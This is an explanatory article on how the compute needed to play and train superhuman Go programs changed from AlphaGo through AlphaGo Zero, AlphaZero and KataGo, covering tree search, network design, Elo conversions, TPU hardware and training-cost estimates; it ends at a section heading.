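# How the compute needed for superhuman Go fell, from AlphaGo Lee to KataGo

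## How neural Go programs learn, search and are rated

Computer Go is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to play Go, a board game for two players. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, became the first to beat a professional on the full-sized board without a head start, defeating the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. By May 2018 Facebook had released for free the code and trained model of a program that had beaten world-champion professionals (Tian and Zitnick, *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, 2018).

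The computation used to reach a given level of play changed enormously over the same few years, which is why people who study AI progress keep returning to Go. Accounts of the period often confuse playing compute with training compute. Playing compute is what a finished program uses to choose its moves. Training compute is everything used to produce that program, including its self-play games. Playing compute fell almost at once, while training compute rose before it fell. Both depend on what a program does between receiving a position and choosing a move.

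### Why brute force fails

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and Black goes first. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones, removing it from the board, by filling every empty intersection next to it. The game ends when one player resigns or both pass in succession. After two passes, the player with the higher score wins. Players score one point for each intersection they occupy or surround, and White gets a bonus for moving second, called komi, which is typically 7.5 points.

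A program with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end, but Black has 361 possible first moves and games are long. Eric Jang, an engineer who rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* that games last 250 to 300 moves under the rules that programs use, which require the players to settle every dispute on the board. Human experts stop much earlier. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) uses figures of about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns, which give 250^150 possible sequences, or roughly 10^360. Its figures for chess, 35 moves and 80 turns, give about 10^123.

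Chess is also far too large to search exhaustively, so chess programs looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula written by experts. Nobody could write a good enough formula for Go. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes this to the fact that influence, territory and the survival of a group all depend on what surrounds them. The best programs before AlphaGo estimated who was ahead by playing many fast, partly random games to the end, and reached the level of a strong amateur.

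### Policy, value and one playout

DeepMind replaced the missing formula with neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many weights that are adjusted during training. Given a Go position, the networks in these programs produce a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability, which estimates how likely that move is to be good. The value estimates who will win, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win), so a value of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning.

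*Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), Dwarkesh Podcast's set of study cards on Jang's lecture, says that the policy reduces the breadth of the search and the value reduces its depth. The program barely searches moves with a tiny policy probability, and it uses the value to estimate the result instead of playing on to the end. Without a policy, a program could compare the values of the positions after each possible move, but that would take up to 361 network evaluations, while the policy needs one.

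Both outputs steer a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The tree starts as a single position, the one on the board, and grows as the search looks ahead. For each move in the tree the program keeps three numbers:

- P, the policy's probability for the move;
- N, how many times the search has passed through the move;
- Q, the average value of the positions it reached that way.

A playout, which the papers also call a simulation or a visit, is one trip down the tree and back. Its four steps are select, expand, evaluate and back up.

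To select, the program starts from the current position and takes the move with the highest score under a rule called PUCT:

score = Q + c × P × √(total N) / (1 + N)

Total N is the sum of N over all moves available in that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores, and Wu (2019) sets it to 1.1 for KataGo in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the policy rates highly but the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as N grows.

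Take a position with three candidate moves after 16 playouts, with invented figures and c = 1.1:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Move B has the highest score because its results so far are better, even though the policy gives A twice the probability of B. The 17th playout therefore goes through B. The program then applies the same rule to the opponent's replies, with the sign of the values reversed, and continues down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in it.

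There the program expands the tree by adding the new position, and evaluates it by running the network once. The policy output gives P for every move from that position, and the value output gives an estimate of the result. Suppose the estimate is −0.40 for the player choosing between A, B and C, because the opponent has a strong answer. To back up, the program retraces the path, adds one to N for each move on it and includes the −0.40 in each average. Move B now has six visits and a Q of (5 × 0.20 − 0.40) / 6 = 0.10. Its score falls to 0.29, A's rises slightly to 0.35, and the next playout goes through A.

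If all moves had the same Q, the visits would settle roughly in proportion to P, as Wu points out, and the search would reproduce the policy. Even small differences in Q change the distribution of visits considerably. The policy prefers A to B by two to one. But if the average values of A, B and C stay at 0.10, 0.15 and 0.02 for 1,600 playouts, the number AlphaGo Zero used for each move in training, the formula sends about 27% of the visits to A, 71% to B and 2% to C.

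In a match the program plays the most visited move rather than the one with the highest Q. Silver and colleagues found visit counts less sensitive to outliers, since a move visited only three times can have an excellent average by luck.

Running the network takes most of the compute in this kind of search, so the compute used in play is roughly the number of playouts multiplied by the compute per evaluation. A better network can reach the same strength with fewer playouts.

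### Learning from human games

AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee, named after the players they beat, were first trained on human games. For AlphaGo Fan, Silver and colleagues trained a policy network to predict the human's next move, using about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server. The network predicted 57% of moves correctly. They then had a copy of it play against its own earlier versions, adjusting the weights to make winning moves more likely. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

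A second network, the value network, learned to predict a game's result from a position. When trained on positions from the human games, it memorised the games, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. DeepMind instead had the improved policy network play over 30 million new games against itself, and trained the value network on one position from each.

AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network that had only imitated humans than with the copy that could beat it. The researchers guessed that this was because humans consider a wider range of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrated on a single move. So a policy that plays well by itself may still guide a search poorly.

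AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee had a second way to evaluate a new position, called a rollout. A rollout is a fast game from that position to the end, with a simple policy choosing the moves for both sides. The winner serves as a noisy estimate of who was ahead. The simple policy took 2 microseconds per move, while the policy network took 3 milliseconds. With the network, a rollout of 200 moves would have taken more than half a second for a single playout. The simple policy was faster but less accurate, matching the human move only 24% of the time.

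AlphaGo Fan gave equal weight to the rollout's result and the value network's estimate. In tests by Silver and colleagues, this mixture won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two. They concluded that the two kinds of evaluation complemented each other. This is good evidence for that program, but it does not show that every Go program needs rollouts. In the same paper, a single evaluation by the value network came close to the accuracy of rollouts with the strong policy network while using 15,000 times less computation, which suggested that a better value network might make rollouts redundant.

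AlphaGo Lee kept this design with larger networks, but its value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo itself played using search. DeepMind repeated this cycle of play and training several times.

### Learning from search

AlphaGo Zero trained only through that cycle, without human games. It used a single network with both a policy and a value output, and no rollouts. Its only input was the black and white stones, whereas earlier versions had also received some hand-designed features (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017).

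Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the loop. The network starts with random weights, so the first games are nonsense. The program plays against itself, running a full search before every move. For each position it stores the share of visits that each move received, written π, and when the game is over it adds the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training then adjusts the weights θ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

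loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's value output and p(a) is its policy probability for move a. The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner, so a value of 0.1 in a game that the player won gives 0.81. The second term, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the policy matches the visit shares. In the example above, a policy of 60%, 30% and 10% against visit shares of 27%, 71% and 2% gives 1.04, while a perfect match would give 0.67. The last term, with a small constant k, penalises large weights, which discourages memorising.

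At regular intervals, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it replaced that network in generating self-play games, and the cycle repeated.

A network can improve by imitating a search that it steers itself, because the search adds information. The policy is an estimate from one look at the position, while the visit shares draw on up to 1,600 further evaluations of positions that lie ahead. When the search finds a strong reply to move A, A's share of the visits falls, and training moves the policy toward that lower share. The next search starts from the corrected policy and can use its 1,600 playouts to find something new. Silver and colleagues class the method as a form of policy iteration, an older technique that alternates between evaluating a way of acting and improving it.

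Search also supplies far more information per game than the result alone. A program could instead learn only by copying the winner's moves. In an illustration from Dwarkesh Podcast, two evenly matched players play 100 games of about 300 moves each, and perhaps one game is decided by a truly better move. That move is mixed in with some 30,000 others that had no particular bearing on the result. The visit shares offer a correction at every move, in lost games as well as won ones.

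This training loop does not guarantee improvement. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang describes how it can fail if the program always resigns early. The training data then contain no finished endgames, so the value output becomes unreliable there, and search carries these errors up the tree until the visit shares are worse than the raw policy. Too few playouts can have a similar effect. The game result, z, protects against this because it comes from the rules of the game and not from the network. AlphaGo Zero played a tenth of its games without resigning, which let the team check that it was not giving up games it could have won.

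DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games, to test how much human examples helped. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting from random play.

The successors kept the loop but changed its details. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which plays chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. AlphaZero trains one network continuously, without the 400-game test. KataGo made more extensive changes, most of them intended to reduce the compute needed for self-play.

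### Elo ratings

To say that one program needs less computation than another for the same strength, one needs a measure of strength. Most of the literature uses Elo, a scale that converts a difference in rating into a chance of winning. If one player's rating is D points above another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player with a 100-point rating lead is expected to win about 64% of games, rising to about 75% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead. Only rating differences are meaningful, so the scale has to be anchored to known players. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation. Without those matches, the AlphaGo ratings would have been unrealistically high, because the programs had played mostly against related programs.

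In DeepMind's tournament, at five seconds per move, AlphaGo Fan rated 3,144, AlphaGo Lee 3,739, and AlphaGo Master, a version from early 2017, 4,858. The final, larger version of AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Its lead of 327 points over AlphaGo Master predicts 87 wins in 100 games. In a separate 100-game match between the two, with two hours of thinking time each, AlphaGo Zero won 89. The ratings therefore predicted the result well in this case, where the two programs were closely related.

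A rating applies to a whole playing system, including its hardware and thinking time. The same tournament included AlphaGo Zero's network without search, playing the move with the highest policy probability. It was rated 3,055, more than 2,000 points below the full program but only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which ran a full search on many machines.

### The programs, 2015 to 2019

Researchers call training tabula rasa when it starts from random play, with no human games or existing program to learn from. AlphaGo Master used AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning method, but its training was not tabula rasa because it started with human games. It also kept the rollouts and the handmade features. In January 2017 it beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games.

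Two later programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, were open attempts to reproduce DeepMind's results. Facebook's AI research group developed ELF OpenGo, which Tian, Ma and colleagues present in *ELF OpenGo* (2019) as an open-source version of AlphaZero. Its 2018 version won 20–0 against several of the world's top 30 players, and Facebook's *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights* (2019) announced a stronger, retrained version. Leela Zero closely copies AlphaGo Zero's design, and volunteers generated its self-play games on their own computers. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) lists both programs among the standard reimplementations.

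David Wu created KataGo at the trading firm Jane Street. It starts from random play and uses no outside games, so it meets the definition, but it is less general than AlphaZero because Wu gave it inputs and training targets specific to Go. Volunteers have continued its training since his runs ended in 2020, and KataGo gained another strong network in April 2026.

| Program | Maker | Date | Tabula rasa? |
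|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | DeepMind | October 2015 (match) | No: human games, then self-play |
| AlphaGo Lee | DeepMind | March 2016 (match) | No: human games, then self-play |
| AlphaGo Master | DeepMind | January 2017 (online games) | No: human games, then AlphaGo Zero's method |
| AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind | October 2017 (publication) | Yes |
| AlphaZero | DeepMind | December 2017 (publication) | Yes |
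| Leela Zero | Volunteers | From 2017 | Yes, by design |
| ELF OpenGo | Facebook AI Research | May 2018; retrained version February 2019 | Yes |
| KataGo | David Wu, Jane Street | 2019 | Yes, with Go-specific inputs and targets |

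## The compute needed to play: from 48 chips to 4

AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 of Google's AI chips when it beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. DeepMind later matched AlphaGo Zero against that same version, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 using four chips in a single machine. The games were played under the conditions of the original match, with two hours of thinking time per program and then up to a minute per move. Because both programs had equal time, the difference in their playing compute depends on the number and speed of their chips.

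AlphaGo Fan used graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for computer graphics that also suit neural networks. The later versions used tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designed specifically for neural networks.

| Program | Chips running the networks | Machines | Elo at 5 seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | Many | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | Many | 3,739 |
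| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | One | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | 4 TPUs | One | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | One evaluation per move | – | 3,055 |

The rating of 5,185 is for the larger of two AlphaGo Zero networks, which trained for 40 days. The smaller network beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days of training.

The versions rank in the same order in games with a head start. David Silver, who led the project, wrote in an online question session in October 2017 that AlphaGo Master could give AlphaGo Lee three free stones and still win, and that AlphaGo Lee could do the same against AlphaGo Fan. He warned that self-play makes a program especially good at beating weaker versions of itself, so these gaps may not hold against other opponents.

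The chip count fell between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee because DeepMind changed the hardware, while keeping most of the method. It fell again between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master because DeepMind changed the method.

### From GPUs to TPUs

In a chart published by DeepMind, Silver and Hassabis put the power needed to run AlphaGo Fan at over 40,000 watts, AlphaGo Lee at about 10,000, and AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero at a small fraction of that. They attributed the earlier reductions to hardware and the later ones to better algorithms. The figures are thermal design power, the maximum heat a machine's cooling has to handle, not measured consumption.

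The figures can be reconstructed from *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), which lists the servers Google used at the time. A server with eight Nvidia K80 processors was rated at 1,838 watts, and a server with four TPUs at 861 watts. AlphaGo Fan's 176 GPUs would fill 22 K80 servers, for a total of about 40,400 watts. AlphaGo Lee's 48 TPUs would fill 12 TPU servers, for about 10,300 watts. Both totals fit the chart, so AlphaGo Fan probably ran on K80s. On the same basis, AlphaGo Zero's single machine comes to 861 watts, a twelfth of AlphaGo Lee's total and about a 47th of AlphaGo Fan's.

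Real consumption was probably lower. Under load, Jouppi and colleagues measured 991 watts for the GPU server and 384 for the TPU server.

If AlphaGo Fan did use K80s, AlphaGo Lee had more computing capacity with 48 chips than AlphaGo Fan had with 176. When Google compared its chips, a TPU ran AlphaGo about 25 times as fast as a K80 processor. At that rate, 48 TPUs do the work of roughly 1,200 K80 processors, about seven times as many as AlphaGo Fan had. AlphaGo Lee could therefore evaluate many more positions per second with about a quarter of the power. Google Cloud said in 2016 that the TPUs had let AlphaGo search faster and look further ahead against Lee Sedol.

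(The figure of 25 needs a little detective work. Jouppi and colleagues tested two networks of AlphaGo's general type, AlphaGo itself and an image-recognition network, without stating which results belong to which. The speed-ups were 25 and 26, so it hardly matters. But one of the two applies each weight 361 times per input, and 361 is the number of points on a Go board.)

Most of this speed comes from specialisation. The first TPU was designed only to run networks that had already been trained. Its main component is a grid of 65,536 multipliers, about 25 times as many as the K80 has. They work on 8-bit whole numbers, so they need far less energy and chip area than the floating-point multipliers common in training.

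Go also suits the chip unusually well. Four of the six programs in Google's test spent much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. But a Go network applies the same weights at every point on the board, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic with each weight it fetches. On the network that is almost certainly AlphaGo, the TPU reached 86 trillion operations per second out of a possible 92 trillion.

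A tree search also needs quick evaluations. The program needs the value of one position before it can sensibly decide where to look next, so it cannot collect thousands of positions and evaluate them together. GPUs of that period needed large batches to reach full speed, but Google ran the Go network in batches of eight.

### Which generation of TPU

Going from 48 chips to four reduced the compute twelvefold only if the chips were the same kind. If the four were second-generation TPUs, which Google announced in May 2017, part of the reduction in chip count would be due to newer hardware.

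AlphaGo Lee played more than a year before that announcement, and Google Cloud has credited the first-generation chip with an important part in the victory. The best evidence for AlphaGo Zero comes from later matches. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaGo Zero played against AlphaZero on four first-generation TPUs and 44 general-purpose processor (CPU) cores. Its earlier match against AlphaGo Lee is unlikely to have used a newer chip, because the AlphaGo Zero paper was submitted on 7 April 2017, according to Silver, and cites Google's description of the first-generation TPU for its hardware. The twelvefold figure for AlphaGo Lee against AlphaGo Zero is therefore fairly safe.

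AlphaGo Master's hardware is harder to establish. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China. Andy Okun, who covered the event for American Go players, reported Silver as saying that this version needed a tenth of AlphaGo Lee's computation and ran on one machine. According to Korean press reports collected by the website 세상의모든계산기 (2017), the machine held four TPUs and was the model Google had just shown at its developer conference, which would make the chips second-generation.

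Silver's figure of a tenth fits first-generation chips better, since 4 out of 48 is a twelfth. But he may have rounded, or counted computation in some other way. This uncertainty affects how much of AlphaGo Master's reduction in chips came from method, but not how much of AlphaGo Zero's did.

### Four networks, one set of games

Someone in the October 2017 question session asked how DeepMind had cut AlphaGo Master's computation to a tenth. Julian Schrittwieser, one of the engineers, answered that the main cause was the new network, which combined policy and value, was better trained and had a better architecture.

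Silver and colleagues at DeepMind tested the architecture separately by training four networks on the same two million games, all from an earlier run of AlphaGo Zero. They gave each network the same search and five seconds per move. Two had separate parts for policy and value, as in AlphaGo Lee, and two combined them. Within each pair, one used ordinary convolutional layers and the other used residual blocks.

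| Network | Main layers to compute per position |
|---|---|
| Separate, convolutional (AlphaGo Lee's design) | 2 × 12 = 24 |
| Combined, convolutional | 12 |
| Separate, residual | 2 × 39 = 78 |
| Combined, residual (AlphaGo Zero's design) | 39 |

Switching to residual blocks added over 600 Elo points, and combining the networks added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead is expected to win about 97 games in 100. All four networks learned from the same games, so better training data cannot explain the differences. This also means the experiment doesn't measure whatever AlphaGo Zero gained over AlphaGo Lee by learning from better games.

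A convolutional layer recalculates each point on the board from a small patch around it. In AlphaGo Zero the patch is 3 × 3, so information travels one point per layer. After 12 such layers, the result at one edge of the board cannot depend on a stone at the opposite edge, 18 points away, but after 39 layers it can. This matters because a distant stone can decide whether a long chase ends in capture.

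Stacking more layers tends to make a network hard to train, because the training signal that corrects the early layers has to pass back through all the later ones. A residual block avoids this problem by adding its input to the output of its two layers. Those layers then only have to learn a correction to the input, and the training signal has a direct path back.

The experiment changed depth and block type together, so its result does not separate their contributions to the 600-point gain. The residual networks won even though each has over three times as many layers to compute and so gets through far fewer playouts in five seconds.

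Combining the networks lets one set of layers do the work of two, so the program can evaluate about twice as many positions in the same time. Silver and colleagues thought the change helped more by making it harder for the network to memorise the training games, because layers that serve both outputs must learn features of a position that are useful for both. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting professional players' moves but better at predicting who would win.

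AlphaGo Lee had separate policy and value networks with 12 layers each, while AlphaGo Zero had a single network with 39 layers. All three networks had the same number of filters per layer. If the filters were also the same size, one evaluation by AlphaGo Zero's network took about 1.6 times as much arithmetic as running both of AlphaGo Lee's. In that case, AlphaGo Zero must have used less compute in play because it evaluated fewer positions.

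The published search speeds are consistent with this. Silver said in Wuzhen that AlphaGo Lee considered 100,000 moves per second. AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds for 1,600 playouts in training, or about 4,000 per second, and Silver and colleagues give the same rate for AlphaZero. AlphaGo Lee's figure is 25 times higher, but this ratio is only a rough guide, since a "move" in Silver's talk may not be the same as a playout.

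### Rollouts and a simpler search

AlphaGo Master used rollouts and still ran on four TPUs, so AlphaGo Zero's lack of rollouts doesn't explain the fall in chips.

Comparisons that count only GPUs and TPUs leave out the drop in CPU use. The networks ran on GPUs or TPUs, but the rollouts ran on CPUs. AlphaGo Fan had 1,202 CPUs alongside its 176 GPUs, while AlphaGo Zero had 44 CPU cores in the 2018 matches. Some of that reduction came from dropping rollouts, and some from no longer having to coordinate a search across many machines.

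The search also became simpler. The older programs added a position to the tree only after the search had reached it often enough. They also kept searching while they waited for the networks, choosing moves with a fast handmade policy until the policy network's output arrived. AlphaGo Zero adds every new position immediately, and each part of the search waits for the network's evaluation. This design is somewhat slower but has fewer parts.

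Silver and colleagues ran no ablation of these changes, so their effect on compute is unknown. They noted that AlphaGo Zero could have run on many machines, and that they chose the simplest search they could. Four TPUs was therefore a design decision, not the minimum needed to beat AlphaGo Lee or the most the program could have used.

### Converting Elo into compute

A gain of 600 Elo points at five seconds per move shows how much stronger a program becomes with the same thinking time. An efficiency gain is the reverse: how much less compute the program needs for the same strength. Going from one to the other requires an exchange rate, namely the number of Elo points that a program gains when its playing compute doubles. If that number is E, then

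efficiency gain = 2^(Elo gain / E)

The tournament gives one estimate of E. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day network rated 3,055 with a single evaluation per move and 5,185 with five seconds of search. The three-day network ran 4,000 playouts per second, which would allow 20,000 in five seconds, but the 40-day network had twice as many layers, so 10,000 is a more reasonable guess. Going from 1 evaluation to 10,000 takes 13.3 doublings, so the gain of 2,130 points works out to about 160 points per doubling. At this rate, a gain of 600 points is equivalent to 13 times as much search, and 1,200 points to about 180 times as much.

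The estimate is very different when based on AlphaGo Fan. In DeepMind's 2016 paper, the full version with 176 GPUs won 77% of its games against a single-machine version with eight. That corresponds to a lead of 210 Elo points for 22 times as many GPUs, or about 47 points per doubling. At that rate, a 600-point gain is equivalent to using about 7,000 times as many GPUs, and a 1,200-point gain to using nearly 50 million times as many.

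| Source of the exchange rate | Elo per doubling | 600 points equals | 1,200 points equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with and without search | 160 | 13 times | 180 times |
| AlphaGo Fan, 8 GPUs and 176 GPUs | 47 | 7,000 times | 50 million times |

The last figure is unreliable. The formula assumes that every doubling of playouts adds the same number of rating points, but the first few playouts usually help much more than the ten-thousandth. The AlphaGo Zero estimate averages over the whole range, while the AlphaGo Fan estimate covers only the late playouts and includes any strength the program lost by splitting its search across many machines. A weak network may also gain less from extra search than a strong one, so it is unclear which program's estimate to use. Both estimates also depend on ratings of closely related programs against each other, which may exaggerate the gaps in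 strength.

Measuring the efficiency gain directly would avoid most of these problems. The test would involve giving the weaker network more thinking time until it won half its games against the stronger one, then comparing their times. If the weaker network's strength levelled off before that point, no amount of time would be enough, and the gain would have no finite value. DeepMind's published comparison holds thinking time fixed, so it doesn't show how much more time the weaker network would need.

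The match between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero gives a lower bound on the saving. AlphaGo Zero won every game with a twelfth of the chips, so it could have matched AlphaGo Lee with even less compute. The exchange rate of 160 points per doubling of playouts allows a rough guess at how much less. AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739 is 684 points above that of the 40-day network without search. The network would need a little over four doublings to close that gap, or about 20 playouts per move, some 500 times fewer than it made in the tournament. Combined with the twelvefold difference in chips, this implies a total saving of about 6,000 times. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several in either direction, but a true figure as low as 12 seems very unlikely.

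### What strong play needs today

Playing Go at this level no longer needs special hardware. In 2018 Silver and colleagues judged a first-generation TPU roughly as fast at running neural networks as an Nvidia Titan V, a GPU sold for desktop computers, though they cautioned that the designs are not directly comparable. By this estimate, AlphaGo Zero's four-TPU match machine was about equal to four high-end graphics cards. AlphaZero used the same machine and won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

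Matching AlphaGo Lee should take much less than that. A typical layer in AlphaGo Zero's network has 256 filters. At each of the board's 361 points, each filter combines a 3 × 3 patch from all 256 outputs of the previous layer, so the layer needs 361 × 9 × 256 × 256, or about 213 million, multiplications. The 40-day network has 79 main layers, so evaluating one position takes about 17 billion multiplications and as many additions. Twenty playouts would need about 0.7 trillion operations. A chip that performs one trillion operations per second could choose a move in under a second, and current phones are faster.

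The figure of 20 playouts is the least certain part of this calculation. Even if the true number were 100, such a chip would need only three or four seconds per move, well within the time limits of a professional game. KataGo is free and plays at a superhuman level on a home computer with one consumer graphics card.

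## The compute needed to train: why it rose before it fell

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee with a twelfth of the chips, but it took far more computation to train. Eric Jang compares three projects by the GPU or TPU time that went into their training:

| Program | Training, in GPU-hours or TPU-hours |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | about 40,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 464,000 |
| KataGo | about 12,000 |

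The hours rise almost twelvefold from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero and then fall almost 40-fold. They are only a rough guide to compute, because one chip can do many times more computation in an hour than another, and Jang gives no source for the AlphaGo Lee figure.

Measuring compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, avoids the first problem. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) found in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first AI models to take more than 10^23 FLOP to train. That was over ten times as much as any earlier model, and the next model on that scale, Google's language model Meena, did not appear until 2020. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) estimates that training compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero.

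### The four-TPU mistake

The finished AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs in matches. For training, Silver and colleagues list 64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers that adjusted the network's weights, but they don't say how many chips played the self-play games. Some readers in 2017 took the four TPUs to be the training hardware and thought the compute needed to train had fallen. *Scientific American*'s "AI versus AI" reported that training "involved four TPUs", and Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called it remarkable that DeepMind had trained the system "in 40 days, on four TPUs".

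One machine could not have played them. At 0.4 seconds per move, it would get through 648,000 moves in three days, or about 3,000 games, and AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), a blog post that Jang cites for his figure, works out how many machines the games would need, assuming 211 moves per game:

- 4.9 million games × 211 moves × 0.4 seconds = 414 million seconds, or about 115,000 machine-hours
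- 115,000 machine-hours / 72 hours = about 1,600 machines
- 115,000 machine-hours × 4 TPUs = about 460,000 TPU-hours

At Google's rental price of $6.50 per TPU-hour, this comes to about $3 million. The same method gives about $35 million for the 40-day run. Jang's total is slightly higher than 460,000, and the difference matches the 64 GPUs running for 72 hours.

The last line of this sum assumes that every self-play game had a four-TPU machine to itself, as the match games did, which is probably wrong. DeepMind did publish the self-play hardware for AlphaZero, so the method can be tested there. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero played 21 million games in 34 hours on 5,000 TPUs, at 0.2 seconds per move. That is 170,000 TPU-hours. The blog post's method would give 985,000 with four TPUs per game, and 246,000 with one. The one-TPU estimate is much closer but still too high, perhaps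 because self-play games ended in fewer than 211 moves.

Search speeds support the same conclusion. AlphaZero evaluated 16,000 positions per second on its four-TPU match machine. In training it ran 800 playouts in 0.2 seconds, or 4,000 per second, which is the speed expected from one TPU. Tian and colleagues, who had to match DeepMind's speed with GPUs when they built ELF OpenGo, also treat 0.4 seconds per move as the speed of a single TPU.

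So the three-day run probably took about 115,000 TPU-hours, on some 1,600 chips. That is a quarter of the usual estimate and still 400 times as many chips as the press reports implied. (It would also mean that AlphaGo Zero's match machine searched about four times as fast as its training games did. The 40-day network would then have made about 40,000 playouts in five seconds, not 10,000, and gained about 140 Elo points per doubling, not 160.)

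### The same runs in FLOP

A second estimate needs no assumption about chips at all:

self-play compute = games × moves per game × playouts per move × FLOP per evaluation

One evaluation by the 40-day network takes about 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP, and the three-day network, with half as many layers, takes half as much.

| | Three-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Residual blocks in the network | 20 | 40 |
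| Games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Moves per game (assumed) | 200 | 200 |
| Playouts per move | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| FLOP per evaluation | 1.7 × 10^10 | 3.4 × 10^10 |
| Total | 2.7 × 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^23 |

The larger run therefore used about twelve times as much compute as the smaller one. Its total is above 10^23 operations, in agreement with Rahman and colleagues. This count, like OpenAI's, treats additions and multiplications as separate operations. A first-generation TPU does whole-number arithmetic, not floating-point, but estimates of this kind usually ignore the difference.

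The number of moves per game is the main assumption. Games played to the end would last 250 to 300 moves, which would raise the totals by a quarter to a half, but AlphaGo Zero resigned most lost games early. The sum also assumes that every playout needs a new evaluation, which overstates the totals. Some playouts reach a finished game and need none, and in the 40-day run the program kept a table of positions it had already met by a different order of moves. The 400-game tests of new networks, held after every 1,000 updates, add roughly 6% to the number of games in the smaller run and 4% in the larger. None of this is likely to change either total by more than a factor of two.

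AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of the smaller run. If the games accumulated at a steady rate, reaching AlphaGo Lee's level took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 4% of what the 40-day run used. The 40-day run produced a program far stronger than AlphaGo Lee, so its total overstates the compute needed to reach the same strength.

### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Lee

DeepMind published neither the number of games nor the training hardware for AlphaGo Master. According to a footnote in the AlphaZero preprint, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero ultimately trained for 100 times as long as the eight hours AlphaZero took to pass AlphaGo Lee. That would be about 33 days, close to AlphaGo Zero's 40. Rough estimates put AlphaGo Master's training compute at about half of AlphaGo Zero's.

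AlphaGo Lee's training compute is harder to estimate because Silver and colleagues say only that training took several months. Jang's figure of 40,000 hours can be compared with estimates for AlphaGo Fan. A contributor to *Paper discussion*, a thread on a Go forum, put the training of AlphaGo Fan's human-imitating policy network at 150 GPU-weeks, or 25,200 GPU-hours. Another quoted the AlphaGo paper, which says the next stage, in which policy networks played each other, used 50 GPUs for one day, or 1,200 GPU-hours. The two stages total 26,400 GPU-hours, excluding the value network's training. AlphaGo Lee had larger networks and trained them for longer, so 40,000 looks reasonable for the networks alone, but it may well leave out the games that AlphaGo Lee played against itself using search.

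How much this matters depends on the hardware. If the 40,000 hours were on K80 processors, which ran AlphaGo at about a 25th of the speed of a TPU, they amount to only 1,600 TPU-hours. AlphaGo Zero needed about 57,000 to reach the same level, some 36 times more. But if DeepMind also used AlphaGo Lee's 48 match TPUs for three months of self-play, that would add over 100,000 TPU-hours, and AlphaGo Lee would have needed more compute than AlphaGo Zero did to reach the same strength. There is no evidence that this happened, and I still think a large rise is likely, but the public record does not rule it out. Even in this unlikely case, AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, at roughly 1.4 million TPU-hours, used over ten times as much compute as AlphaGo Lee.

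### Why self-play takes almost all the compute

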